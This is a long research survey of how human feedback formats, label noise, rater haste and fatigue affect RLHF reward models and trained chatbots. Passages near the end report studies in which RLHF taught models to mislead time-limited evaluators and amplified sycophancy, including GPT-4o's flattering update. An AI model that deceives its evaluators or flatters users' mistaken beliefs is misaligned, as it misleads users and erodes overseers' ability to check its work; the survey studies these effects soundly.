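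A rough calculation separates the time spent once per answer from the time spent on each rating. The coarse format required three ratings for a whole answer, and the fine format required 18 for six sentences. If each rating takes the same time, the 15 extra ratings took about 15 seconds each. That leaves about 195 seconds per answer for work common to both formats, such as understanding the answer and working out whether the medicine is right. So most of the time in the coarse format was indeed fixed, though little of it went to reading alone. The fine format still nearly doubled the total time because it required six times as many ratings.

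For each pair of answers, raters marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons in 36 extra seconds. That is 3.5 seconds per passage, barely enough time for the clicks. Raters had probably noticed most of these faults while reading, as they would have in a plain comparison, and seeing them marked on the screen may have sped up the final choice.

Raters who marked passages could leave the rest blank, while the physicians had to judge every sampled sentence, including whether a sentence about the shape of a ringworm rash explained any risks.

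An experiment with robot videos shows the same pattern more clearly. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a reward model that estimates a robot's progress on a task such as assembling a model aeroplane. Twelve raters labelled 100 recordings in four formats, and two reviewers checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions.

| What raters recorded | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
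|---|---|---|
| Where each step of the task ended | 1.1 | 96% |
| Where the robot fumbled or failed | 1.4 | 90% |
| Both | 1.5 | 90% |
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |

Assuming raters watched at normal speed, marking the steps added 0.1 minutes per minute of video, marking the failures added 0.4, and marking both added 0.5. Progress scores added 1.6 minutes, more than the watching itself. Deciding whether the aeroplane is 60% or 65% finished is much harder than seeing that a robot has dropped a screw.

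Cao and colleagues used a program to calculate their numbers from the raters' marks. Progress rises more slowly while the robot fumbles, and falls back to the start of the current step if the robot drops the screw. The format raters use can therefore differ from the format used for training, which may be the most useful lesson for anyone designing a feedback task. The acceptance rates are weaker evidence because they measure whether raters followed the instructions, and simpler instructions are easier to follow.

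Coarse formats can also require more reading than fine ones. *onPanda* compared its word-by-word correction tool with ranking four answers and with editing one answer by hand. With the tool, a rater replaces the first wrong word, and the model rewrites the rest of the answer from that point. The median time per prompt was 330 seconds with the tool, 336 for ranking and 681 for editing by hand. The average was 684 seconds for ranking and 516 for the tool, because reviewing four long answers to a hard prompt could take very long.

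Corrections also produced slightly more training data, yielding 7.4 pairs of better and worse answers per prompt, while ranking four answers yields six. For ten of the 21 prompts, none of the four ranked answers was good enough to use as an example, and ranking gives raters no way to improve them. These figures are only suggestive, because there were only three raters and the tool was tested by its own developers.

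Ranking summaries can take raters longer than picking the best one, even when the amount of reading is the same. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained raters at Google judge sets of five summaries. In the old task, the raters picked the best summary. In the new one, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, using a screen that could highlight a chosen word wherever it appeared. The new task took longer, and agreement between raters fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

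The raters had used the old screen for at least six months, and the researchers changed the screen and the task together, so either change could be responsible. Agreement over the last 100 items on the new screen was 0.52, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

The effort of reading also varies, because raters decide how much to read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of chatbot answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers, which is where the false claim about 1900 appeared in the leap-year example. In 54% of cases they reread something, most often the answer they went on to choose.

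A rater comparing answers can stop reading as soon as one looks better. Questions about particular sentences make those sentences harder to skip, so some of the extra time that fine-grained formats take may be spent on reading that developers assume raters already do.

More time does not always mean more care. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who reread an answer tended to agree more with other raters, but longer reading times were associated with lower agreement. Difficult pairs probably cause both the slow reading and the disagreement.

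Asking for more detail therefore seems to add little work when raters record something they have already noticed, but a lot when every extra box requires a new decision. The length of the output matters less than CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation might suggest. By the measure from the worked budget, a format that takes 92% longer would have to raise the reliability of a judgement from 0.60 to about 0.74 to justify the extra time.

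### Do finer judgements agree better?

When the physicians rated sentences, they agreed with each other more about correctness but much less about relevance. Near the end of the study, each physician rated six answers again, which shows how often they agreed with their own earlier ratings.

| Quality | Kappa, whole answers | Kappa, sentences | Same rating again, whole answers | Same rating again, sentences |
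|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Explains risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 47% | 67% |

According to the researchers, a rater can judge a factual error from one sentence. But relevance depends on how the sentences fit together, and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. One physician found the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they still had to be read in context.

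This makes sense, but the rise in agreement about correctness is less impressive than it looks. The study used a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone, regardless of how often raters pick each one. With two options, chance agreement is always 50%, so if nearly every answer gets the same rating, this kappa will be high even when raters are not paying attention.

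That may have happened here. The researchers also combined the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was, and kappa for these verdicts was 0.88. The average correctness score in the sentence format was about 0.97 out of 1, and two raters who chose "correct" at random 97% of the time would also get a kappa of about 0.88. The physicians were surely not rating at random, but their agreement can't show that they were better at finding errors. They also didn't repeat their own correctness ratings more often in the sentence format, although six answers are too few to prove much.

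The scores themselves are a better argument for sentence ratings. When the physicians rated whole answers, doctors' answers averaged only 0.78 for correctness, while the two models scored 0.92 and 0.93. With sentence ratings, the doctors' answers rose to 0.99 and the models scored 0.98 and 0.93. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and the researchers suspect that physicians rating whole answers partly mistook length and elaboration for correctness, and that rating one sentence at a time prevented this.

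If so, the fine format removed a shortcut that the physicians shared. Alternatively, a short answer may leave out something important, and a physician could fairly mark the whole answer down for that even if each sentence in it is true. The experiment did not separately check which scores were right.

To reduce the work, *CQA-Eval* also recommends a compromise in which physicians rate three sentences per answer instead of six. The researchers tested this by drawing three of the six existing ratings at random. The results correlated at more than 0.8 with the full set, and for correctness and risks they varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did. But the three ratings are half of the set they were compared with, so the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated to one another.

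The time saved is also uncertain. Rating three sentences would take about 230 seconds if the time fell in proportion, slightly less than a whole-answer rating. It would take about 330 seconds if raters still needed as long to understand the answer. Sampling three of six sentences is also a poor way to catch an isolated mistake, since a single false sentence has an even chance of being left out.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that raters using the most elaborate of three formats took 15.7% less time than raters making plain choices, and agreed with each other more. But each format had its own group of five raters, so the faster group may have contained faster people.

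### Making the comparison easier

Developers can also keep the plain comparison and help raters with it. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. The interface shows less relevant claims in grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. In the leap-year example, "1900 was a leap year" would appear on its own line instead of in the middle of a paragraph.

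The researchers recruited 160 people online. Each person judged five pairs of answers on an ordinary screen and five on the new one. A judgement counted as accurate if it matched the choice recorded in a public Anthropic dataset. Accuracy was 61.6% on the ordinary screen and 66.3% on the new one, or roughly one more matching choice for every four raters. The new screen added 18 seconds per comparison on average.

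The gain was larger among less certain raters. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 6.4 points among the 138 raters who had not given their own certainty the top score. They had seen a similar pattern in a simulation, where splitting answers into claims helped most when the simulated raters chose erratically. Several real raters said they would use the new screen for complicated questions and the ordinary one for simple questions, where the extra information distracted them.

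These accuracy figures look low partly because the recorded choices contain errors. By the earlier estimate, about one label in four from Anthropic's raters is wrong, so even a perfect rater would match only about 75% of them. With a maximum of about 75%, an improvement of almost five points is considerable.

The new screen also looks worth the extra 18 seconds per comparison. If the recorded choices were all correct, the formula for information per label would give about 0.04 bits for an ordinary comparison and 0.08 for one on the new screen. Doubling the information justifies the added time as long as an ordinary comparison took more than 18 seconds, which it very probably did, since the researchers had left out answers of fewer than five sentences.

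However, the study used only ten pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded questions that required specialist knowledge and pairs in which one answer was much longer. So the experiment shows that raters can navigate two answers more easily, but it doesn't test whether they catch a false claim or resist a preference for the longer answer. Shi and colleagues consider the screen unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole. One rater warned that people could analyse the claims without reading the answers properly.

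In a follow-up with 36 people, the researchers removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the connecting lines and about 63% without the grey text. Each figure comes from only 108 judgements, too few to tell which feature helps.

### Felt effort and overload

Rating individual sentences took the physicians nearly twice as long as rating whole answers, but felt only somewhat harder. On a seven-point workload questionnaire, mental demand averaged 4.5 for sentence ratings and 4.0 for whole-answer ratings, while effort averaged 4.8 and 4.0. The physicians also felt slightly less rushed and more successful when rating sentences, and their frustration was lower, at 1.5 compared with 2.5. With only six people, a half-point difference in the average amounts to three points across the whole group, so only the general pattern is informative. The physician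 who preferred sentence ratings despite finding them more demanding said that this format gave the ratings more depth.

Making a task feel easier doesn't necessarily save time either. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) tested a tool for labelling conversations between customers and a chatbot. The tool shows the instructions next to the text, blocks invalid labels and can guide an unsure rater to a label with yes-or-no questions. Ten people spent 25 minutes with the tool and 25 minutes with a spreadsheet, and half of them started with the tool.

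None of the ten raters reported a higher mental load with the tool, and the average was clearly lower, but the number of labels they completed differed by less than 2% between the tool and the spreadsheet. With the tool, they didn't have to look up rules or remember columns, but they still had to read the conversations and decide on labels. All ten completed more labels in their second session, whichever format they used, so practice affected their speed more than the tool did. They already knew the spreadsheet program but had never seen the new tool, so they might become faster with it as they use it more.

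A lower load may still matter over a long day, because Henley and Piorkowski noticed signs of fatigue after about an hour. But raters' opinions of a new tool deserve some caution. All six raters in Gooding and colleagues' study called the highlighting feature useful, including one who had never highlighted a word. The researchers suggest that people may praise a new tool to please their employer.

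Training raters can overload them as well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem that arises even when raters only pick between two options. The method used to train the AI assumes that people choose by a particular rule, and the AI learns the wrong preferences if they use another. Raters compared two short clips of a delivery vehicle's route in a simple game. One rule favours the route that collects more points during the clip, and the other favours the route with less regret, which is how far each move falls short of the best possible one.

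The researchers taught one group of ten people to add up points and another to calculate regret, while a third group learned neither rule. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than untrained raters in the delivery game they had practised on. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new groups, who learned a rule in the delivery game but had to apply it in a different game about a spaceship, and only the points rule carried over.

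Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game tired people out. Consistent with this, raters in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. But untrained raters already chose much as the regret rule predicts, so training also had less room to change choices.

Changing the question is a much lighter intervention, since a new wording adds almost nothing to the rater's work. When the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people's choices moved slightly but significantly towards the points rule. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game. Each group had only nine people, but a developer who cares about accuracy could still try asking which answer is more accurate before designing a more elaborate form.

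### What a model learned from marked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues also trained a model on their detailed feedback, which few studies of formats do. They gave each marked answer back to the model that had written it, a small version of Llama 3.1, and told it to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. Each fix produced a new version of the answer. Every pair of consecutive versions became a training example, with the later version treated as better.

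A plain comparison gives one training pair. With an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each answer, the full procedure gives 10.4 pairs (1 + 4.7 + 4.7). The researchers caution against simply counting pairs, since a model may learn less from a pair that differs in one phrase than from a pair of entirely different answers.

Their experiment shows why the warning matters. They trained copies of the same model on different kinds of pairs, and four people then compared the copies' responses to 40 new prompts. The table gives each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that works like the Bradley-Terry model.

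| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| The better and worse of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| An answer before and after the first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| An answer before and after all revisions | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all of them | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all neighbouring versions scored 169 points more than the one trained on plain choices, which means people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. Nearly all the gain remained when the researchers cut the number of pairs to 277, so the quantity of data can't be the main reason for it. The pairs themselves were more useful, probably because a revised answer was often better than anything the model had produced unaided, whereas the preferred answer in a plain comparison may still be poor.

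The size of the gain is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The training procedures also differed. The model learned to imitate the finished rewrites before learning from pairs of revisions, and the researchers left out this imitation step when training on plain choices. Imitation alone didn't help, however, and gave a score of 1377.

A more important question is how much the raters' marks contributed. The model did the rewriting, and the researchers did not test how well it revised its answers without human marks, or with marks from another model. Raters hardly agreed on which exact passages to mark. Nobody had asked them to list every fault, so two raters could mark different real mistakes. But the low agreement leaves open whether the model needed those particular marks or mainly benefited from a chance to improve its work.

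Cao and colleagues' training results have a similar gap, because they did not train a model on the slower numerical scores. They trained an existing reward model for robots on progress scores calculated from raters' marks, then tested how often it scored a well-executed moment above a badly executed one from the same step. It did so 84% of the time for the aeroplane and 87% for a toy car, compared with 64% and 76% when it was trained on its original kind of target. The simple marks were therefore good enough to train on, but the results don't show whether raters' extra effort on numerical scores would have produced a better model.

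## Training experiments: what label format and rater haste do to a model

Information lost in the labels matters to a developer only if the trained model ends up worse. Researchers can test this by training the same model on different kinds of labels for the same answers, or by deliberately corrupting some of the labels. In many of these experiments, they train only a reward model and don't use it to train a chatbot.

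### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also had people compare the same answers in pairs, with the option to call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the ones people had made directly.

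The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most of the disagreements were partial, with one format producing a winner and the other a tie (45% of pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs.

Raters also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this with a more lenient rule, which gives half a point when only one of the two labels is a tie. By that rule, agreement between a fourth rater and the combined choice of three others was 62.7%, and agreement between the two formats was 63%. Changing the format therefore seems to have altered the results about as much as changing the rater did, and ordinary disagreement among raters may explain much of the conflict between the formats.

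The researchers had too few human labels for the training experiment, so they used labels from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, which their training method could not use, so the two usable sets were about the same size. They trained one reward model on each set and used it to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged the picks against answers from another OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate compared with picking an Alpaca answer at random.

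| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. But with 553 prompts, a 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the model trained on comparisons had a clear lead in one test and no clear lead in the other. Ratings also produced more ties in the human data (41% of pairs, against 31% for comparisons), so they may be worse at revealing a difference between two models.

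Later work suggests another reason for the lead. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. A model that wins only in side-by-side tests might give better answers or just have a more appealing style.

### What the strength of a preference adds

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared label formats using only human labels. For most pairs of answers, at least three raters scored both from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down their reasons.

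The formats agreed closely here. Recorded preferences had a 0.90 correlation with differences in helpfulness scores, probably because the same people gave both and the researchers combined several raters' labels. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so comparisons captured differences that the scale missed.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 70B as reward models on about 6,800 pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

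| Human labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 91.5 |
| Winner and strength, with a larger required gap for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Winner and strength, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winner only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winner and strength (weighted) | 93.7 |
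| Written reasons and winner | 88.1 |
| Winner only, trained in the same way as the written reasons | 90.0 |

Training on how strongly raters preferred a response, as well as which one they chose, raised the model's overall score by 1.2 points, or about 14% fewer errors. For a model that had already learned from ratings, the gain was 1.0 point. The gain depended on the training method, since requiring a larger gap between the two responses when the preference was stronger did no better than training on the choice alone. It also varied by task, with scores rising by 3.2 points on hard chat tasks and 2.7 on safety but falling by 1.9 on reasoning. Each overall score has a sampling error of at least half a point, so the 1.2-point gain is modest.

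This result may still understate the value of strength labels, because Wang and colleagues had used them to clean the data for every model. Suppose two raters find A slightly better and a third finds B slightly better. The average preference rounds to zero, so the researchers would have dropped the pair. A developer who knew only which response each rater preferred would have kept it as a two-to-one win for A. The "winner only" model therefore had cleaner labels than raters could have supplied by picking winners alone.

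Written reasons lowered the reward model's score from 90.0 to 88.1. The model had to write out a comparison of the two answers before naming a winner. The researchers warn that their set of free-form reasons was small. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment with marked passages, a model used people's criticisms to rewrite its answers, which may be a better use of written feedback.

In the finished chatbots, the advantage of strength labels nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues trained Llama directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. Strength labels raised the score on one test from 52.8 to 52.9, and on another from 40.4 to 41.0, where the standard error was about 1.7. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, one algorithm scored 58.6 on the first test and another scored 85.0.

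Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found a larger benefit with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method learns how big a gap in scores corresponds to "slightly better" or "much better", so nobody has to set these values by hand. A reward model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for one trained only on which response won. But when the researchers repeated the test with two other base models on the same data, older ways of using strength labels scored higher.

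They also report that the average error, measured as how far the wrong answer outscored the right one, shrank by 87%. This figure is hard to interpret because reward models have no common scale, and the new method includes a penalty that keeps scores small.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment in which labels recording which of two preferences was stronger made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random. Reversing half leaves no information, because each label is then as likely to be wrong as right. The trained models still told the better answer from the worse one about as well, although their scores tracked the strength of preferences less well. The labels showing which answer was better were still correct, and they seem to have been enough to teach the models to pick the better answer.

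### Random errors in the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random picks from the seven-point scale, which runs from "much worse" through a tie to "much better". A tired rater who clicks without reading might produce similar labels. A random pick has a three-in-seven chance of marking the worse response as better.

| Labels replaced | Labels that now name the wrong winner | RewardBench score | Score on a second test, RM-Bench |
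|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| All | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Replacing a quarter of the labels lowered the model's score by about four points on one test and did not lower it on the other. The four-point drop may be partly chance, because scores varied almost as much between training runs with much milder errors, where the researchers moved some or all of the labels one step up or down the scale. Moving all of them gave a score of 84.6, slightly higher than with the original labels.

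Moving a label one step can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it can't reverse a preference. The researchers call these errors systematic, but they chose the direction of each one at random, so the test doesn't cover a bias that always shifts labels in the same direction.

The Bradley-Terry model helps explain why random errors do limited damage. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and coin flips replace a quarter of their choices. The better answer now wins 72.5% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.97 between the two scores instead of 1.39, but still scores the better answer higher. The smaller gap is harder to detect with few labels. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the developer would need about 78% more labels to measure the gap as precisely as before.

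*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data are wrong, well above the 25% implied by how often raters agree. If raters erred independently 39% of the time, two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs, but Anthropic's raters agreed on 63%. Either the new estimate is too high or the raters share many of their errors. The paper also found that errors are concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts and that reward models tend to memorise the errors. Afsharrad and colleagues spread their errors evenly, which probably makes them easier for a model to handle.

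### More pairs or more raters per pair

A developer with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. In two studies from neighbouring fields, labelling more items worked better. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of emotion labels, spreading the budget over more items did better than repeat labels in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. A second label on the same item still helped, but each further one added less. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that search models ranked results better after training on many queries with one relevant passage each than on fewer queries with several. However, the extra labels in that study marked new passages rather than giving second opinions on the same one.

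Repeat labels also reveal which pairs people disagree about. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is and gives disputed pairs less weight. With the scaling constant in their formula set to 1, a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous one. The researchers report that this method produces better models than standard training.

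The method measures raters' reliability largely by how well they agree with one another, so a careful rater will seem unreliable if most of the others take the same shortcut.

Careful selection can also make up for a smaller dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a curated collection of 16 million. It beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair they labelled, but the researchers do not compare the quick labels with the slow ones.

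### Hurried evaluators

None of these studies tested haste directly, which would require giving two groups of raters different amounts of time for the same pairs and training a model on each group's labels. *ACT as Human* (2025) comes closest. It varied how many AI-written labels people checked, and more checking generally improved both the labels and the model trained on them. This supports the link between better labels and a better model, but the study didn't vary the time per label.

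In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators only three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long stories. After RLHF, the model's answers won approval more often but were hardly more correct, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before.

The time limit applied to the people who tested the model, not to those whose labels had trained it. For the stories, one reward model was trained on general human preferences and another on data for the same task. For programming, the reward came from running simple tests. The experiment therefore shows that hurried people can miss errors in a trained model's answers, but not that hurried labeling caused those errors.

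Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's set-up. The code cut the stories so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions, and the reward models did not receive the stories. The model could therefore learn to sound right with little chance of learning to answer correctly.

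Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone didn't cause the original decline. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

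A reward model that isn't given the story is in much the same position as a rater who has no time to read it. The original study's first author defended leaving the story out by saying that human judges in earlier work could not see the whole story either. The faulty set-up may therefore approximate very severe haste fairly well, though few developers would train a model that way on purpose.

### How training amplifies a consistent bias

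Collecting more labels reduces random errors but not a bias that most raters share. Training can enlarge that bias, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of raters in an altered state.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a user states something false, and a share $p$ of the model's answers initially agree. In the same idealised version of RLHF as in that example, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward score and $\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new share $p'$ follows from

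$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average among answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

For example, suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, so the agreeing answer scores about 0.4 higher in the Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of the original model's answers agree with the user, training with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ raises that to 39%. With the same mild rater preference, a weaker penalty of 0.2 raises it to 76%, and 0.1 raises it to 96%.

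Shapira and colleagues also show that the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs with one answer of each kind, are positive. This holds if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win does not by itself determine whether training makes agreement more common. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, about −0.1. Average scores decide the outcome only when the penalty is strong and training changes the model very little. Under a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and agreement in this example would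 become more common.

The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

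The reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a separate chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

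This is good evidence that optimisation strengthens whatever the reward model favours, but weaker evidence about the raters. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone, and the researchers did not trace the reward models' preferences back to particular labels. They do cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found in human preference data that raters were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering.

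Answers can also get longer during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the most successful chatbot's answers averaged 2,200 characters, 27% more than the original Llama model's 1,729. Its score on a test that corrects for length also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, so the extra text was probably not just padding. The researchers did not test whether their raters' preference for longer answers caused the increase in length.

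## Fatigue among exam raters: a shift experiment and scoring records

Wrong labels can make a trained model worse, but in most experiments the researchers created the errors by changing labels at random. These experiments don't show whether long hours lead real raters to make more mistakes. Testing organisations are well placed to find out, because they know what score many responses should get and record who scored each response and when.

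### An experiment on shifts and breaks

In the speaking part of the TOEFL, raters score candidates' recorded answers. *A Study on the Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four work patterns, which differed in shift length (the total scoring time in a day) and session length (the time a rater spends on a task without stopping). The raters scored about 14,000 answers to four speaking tasks. Experts had already scored 5,446 of these answers, so the researchers could count errors instead of relying on agreement between raters.

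On average, raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more accurate and more consistent. They were also more productive, so these gains did not come simply from working more slowly. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six hours in three two-hour sessions.

Ling and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as high, so the differences between work patterns were probably modest. An employer can't work out from a ranking of the patterns how many errors an extra break would prevent. Listening may also tire people differently from reading. A tired rater can finish an essay early by skipping the last paragraph, but has to sit through a recording and may stop paying attention.

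Earlier experiments had often found no effect of fatigue, but many of them used short or easy tasks. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) review several in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*. In a 1955 experiment, college students rated their own preferences for only 20 minutes. In a 2011 experiment, three raters marked 400-word essays on a screen for four hours. They said they were tired, but their scores showed no sign of fatigue. With only three raters, the researcher could easily have missed a small effect.

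### 644,670 scores with known answers

Raters in an experiment may behave differently from raters on an ordinary working day. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied raters at their ordinary work, using records from the English tests that about 1.7 million American students took in spring 2017. Supervisors had mixed pre-scored responses into the raters' queues at a rate of 5%. Over the season, 1,329 raters gave these responses 644,670 scores. The responses were short pieces of writing or research worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and Palermo left out the full essays.

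On average, scores differed from the expert score by 0.15 points, which means that raters were one point off on about one response in seven. This average difference shrank by an estimated less than 0.001 points a day. Individual raters had better and worse days, but there was no general decline in accuracy.

Raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than daytime raters. Their scores were 0.012 points further from the expert scores, or about one extra one-point error in every 83 responses. The 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.023, so the true difference could be close to zero. Palermo suggests that evening raters may have been tired from another job. But evening shifts lasted 3.75 hours and day shifts 6.5, so evening raters also got less practice in each shift. If tiredness from the length of the shift were all that mattered, evening raters should have been more accurate than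 daytime raters.

Palermo also found that differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, because some answers are hard to score. Differences between raters and between questions each accounted for only 3%, and differences between teams for 1%.

The 3% covers only lasting differences between raters, so a rater's condition could still matter. If every rater scored well at ten in the morning and badly at four in the afternoon, their averages would all be the same, and the afternoon errors would fall in the 71% of the variation that the model doesn't explain.

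### How fatigue could stay hidden in these records

Palermo's count of days cannot show whether raters get worse during a shift. If they recover overnight, the first day and the twentieth will look alike even if they rate poorly every afternoon.

The day count also reset to zero whenever a rater began scoring a new question, so someone three weeks into the job could be on day zero. Raters usually get better at scoring a question as they see more answers to it, which could cancel out a gradual decline from tiredness.

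The scale also limits the size of errors. A rater who enters 1 for every response without reading it cannot be more than one point off, while the same habit on a six-point scale could produce much larger errors. Short answers also give a tired rater less text to skip than an essay would.

Monitoring may hide fatigue because supervisors catch and correct its effects. When a rater did badly on pre-scored responses, supervisors re-read more of that rater's work and gave feedback. The company could dismiss raters who did not improve, so the group scoring in the last week was not quite the same as in the first. Monitoring is good for the students, but it means the results describe fatigue under close supervision. Raters without pre-scored responses in their queue might do worse.

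A straight-line trend over many days, like Palermo's, would also miss a brief slump, such as the drop in reliability on the last day of the College Board's 1963 reading.

### How position in the pile affects a grade

University grading is much less closely supervised, and a large set of records from it does show a decline. Canvas is software that universities use to collect and grade students' work. By default, it lists students for grading alphabetically by surname, so graders usually reach Anderson long before Zhu. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li used grades that people gave at the University of Michigan between 2014 and 2022. They removed attendance marks, pass/fail tasks, very small and very large classes, and submissions graded in under five seconds, which left about 10 million of the 30 million records.

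To measure the effect of position, the researchers took the 4.36 million submissions from piles of between 5 and 60 per grader. They put all assignments on one scale by subtracting the assignment's average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation (SD). They then fitted a regression of this form:

$$y = \beta_{\text{position}} + \gamma X + \text{grader} + \text{error}$$

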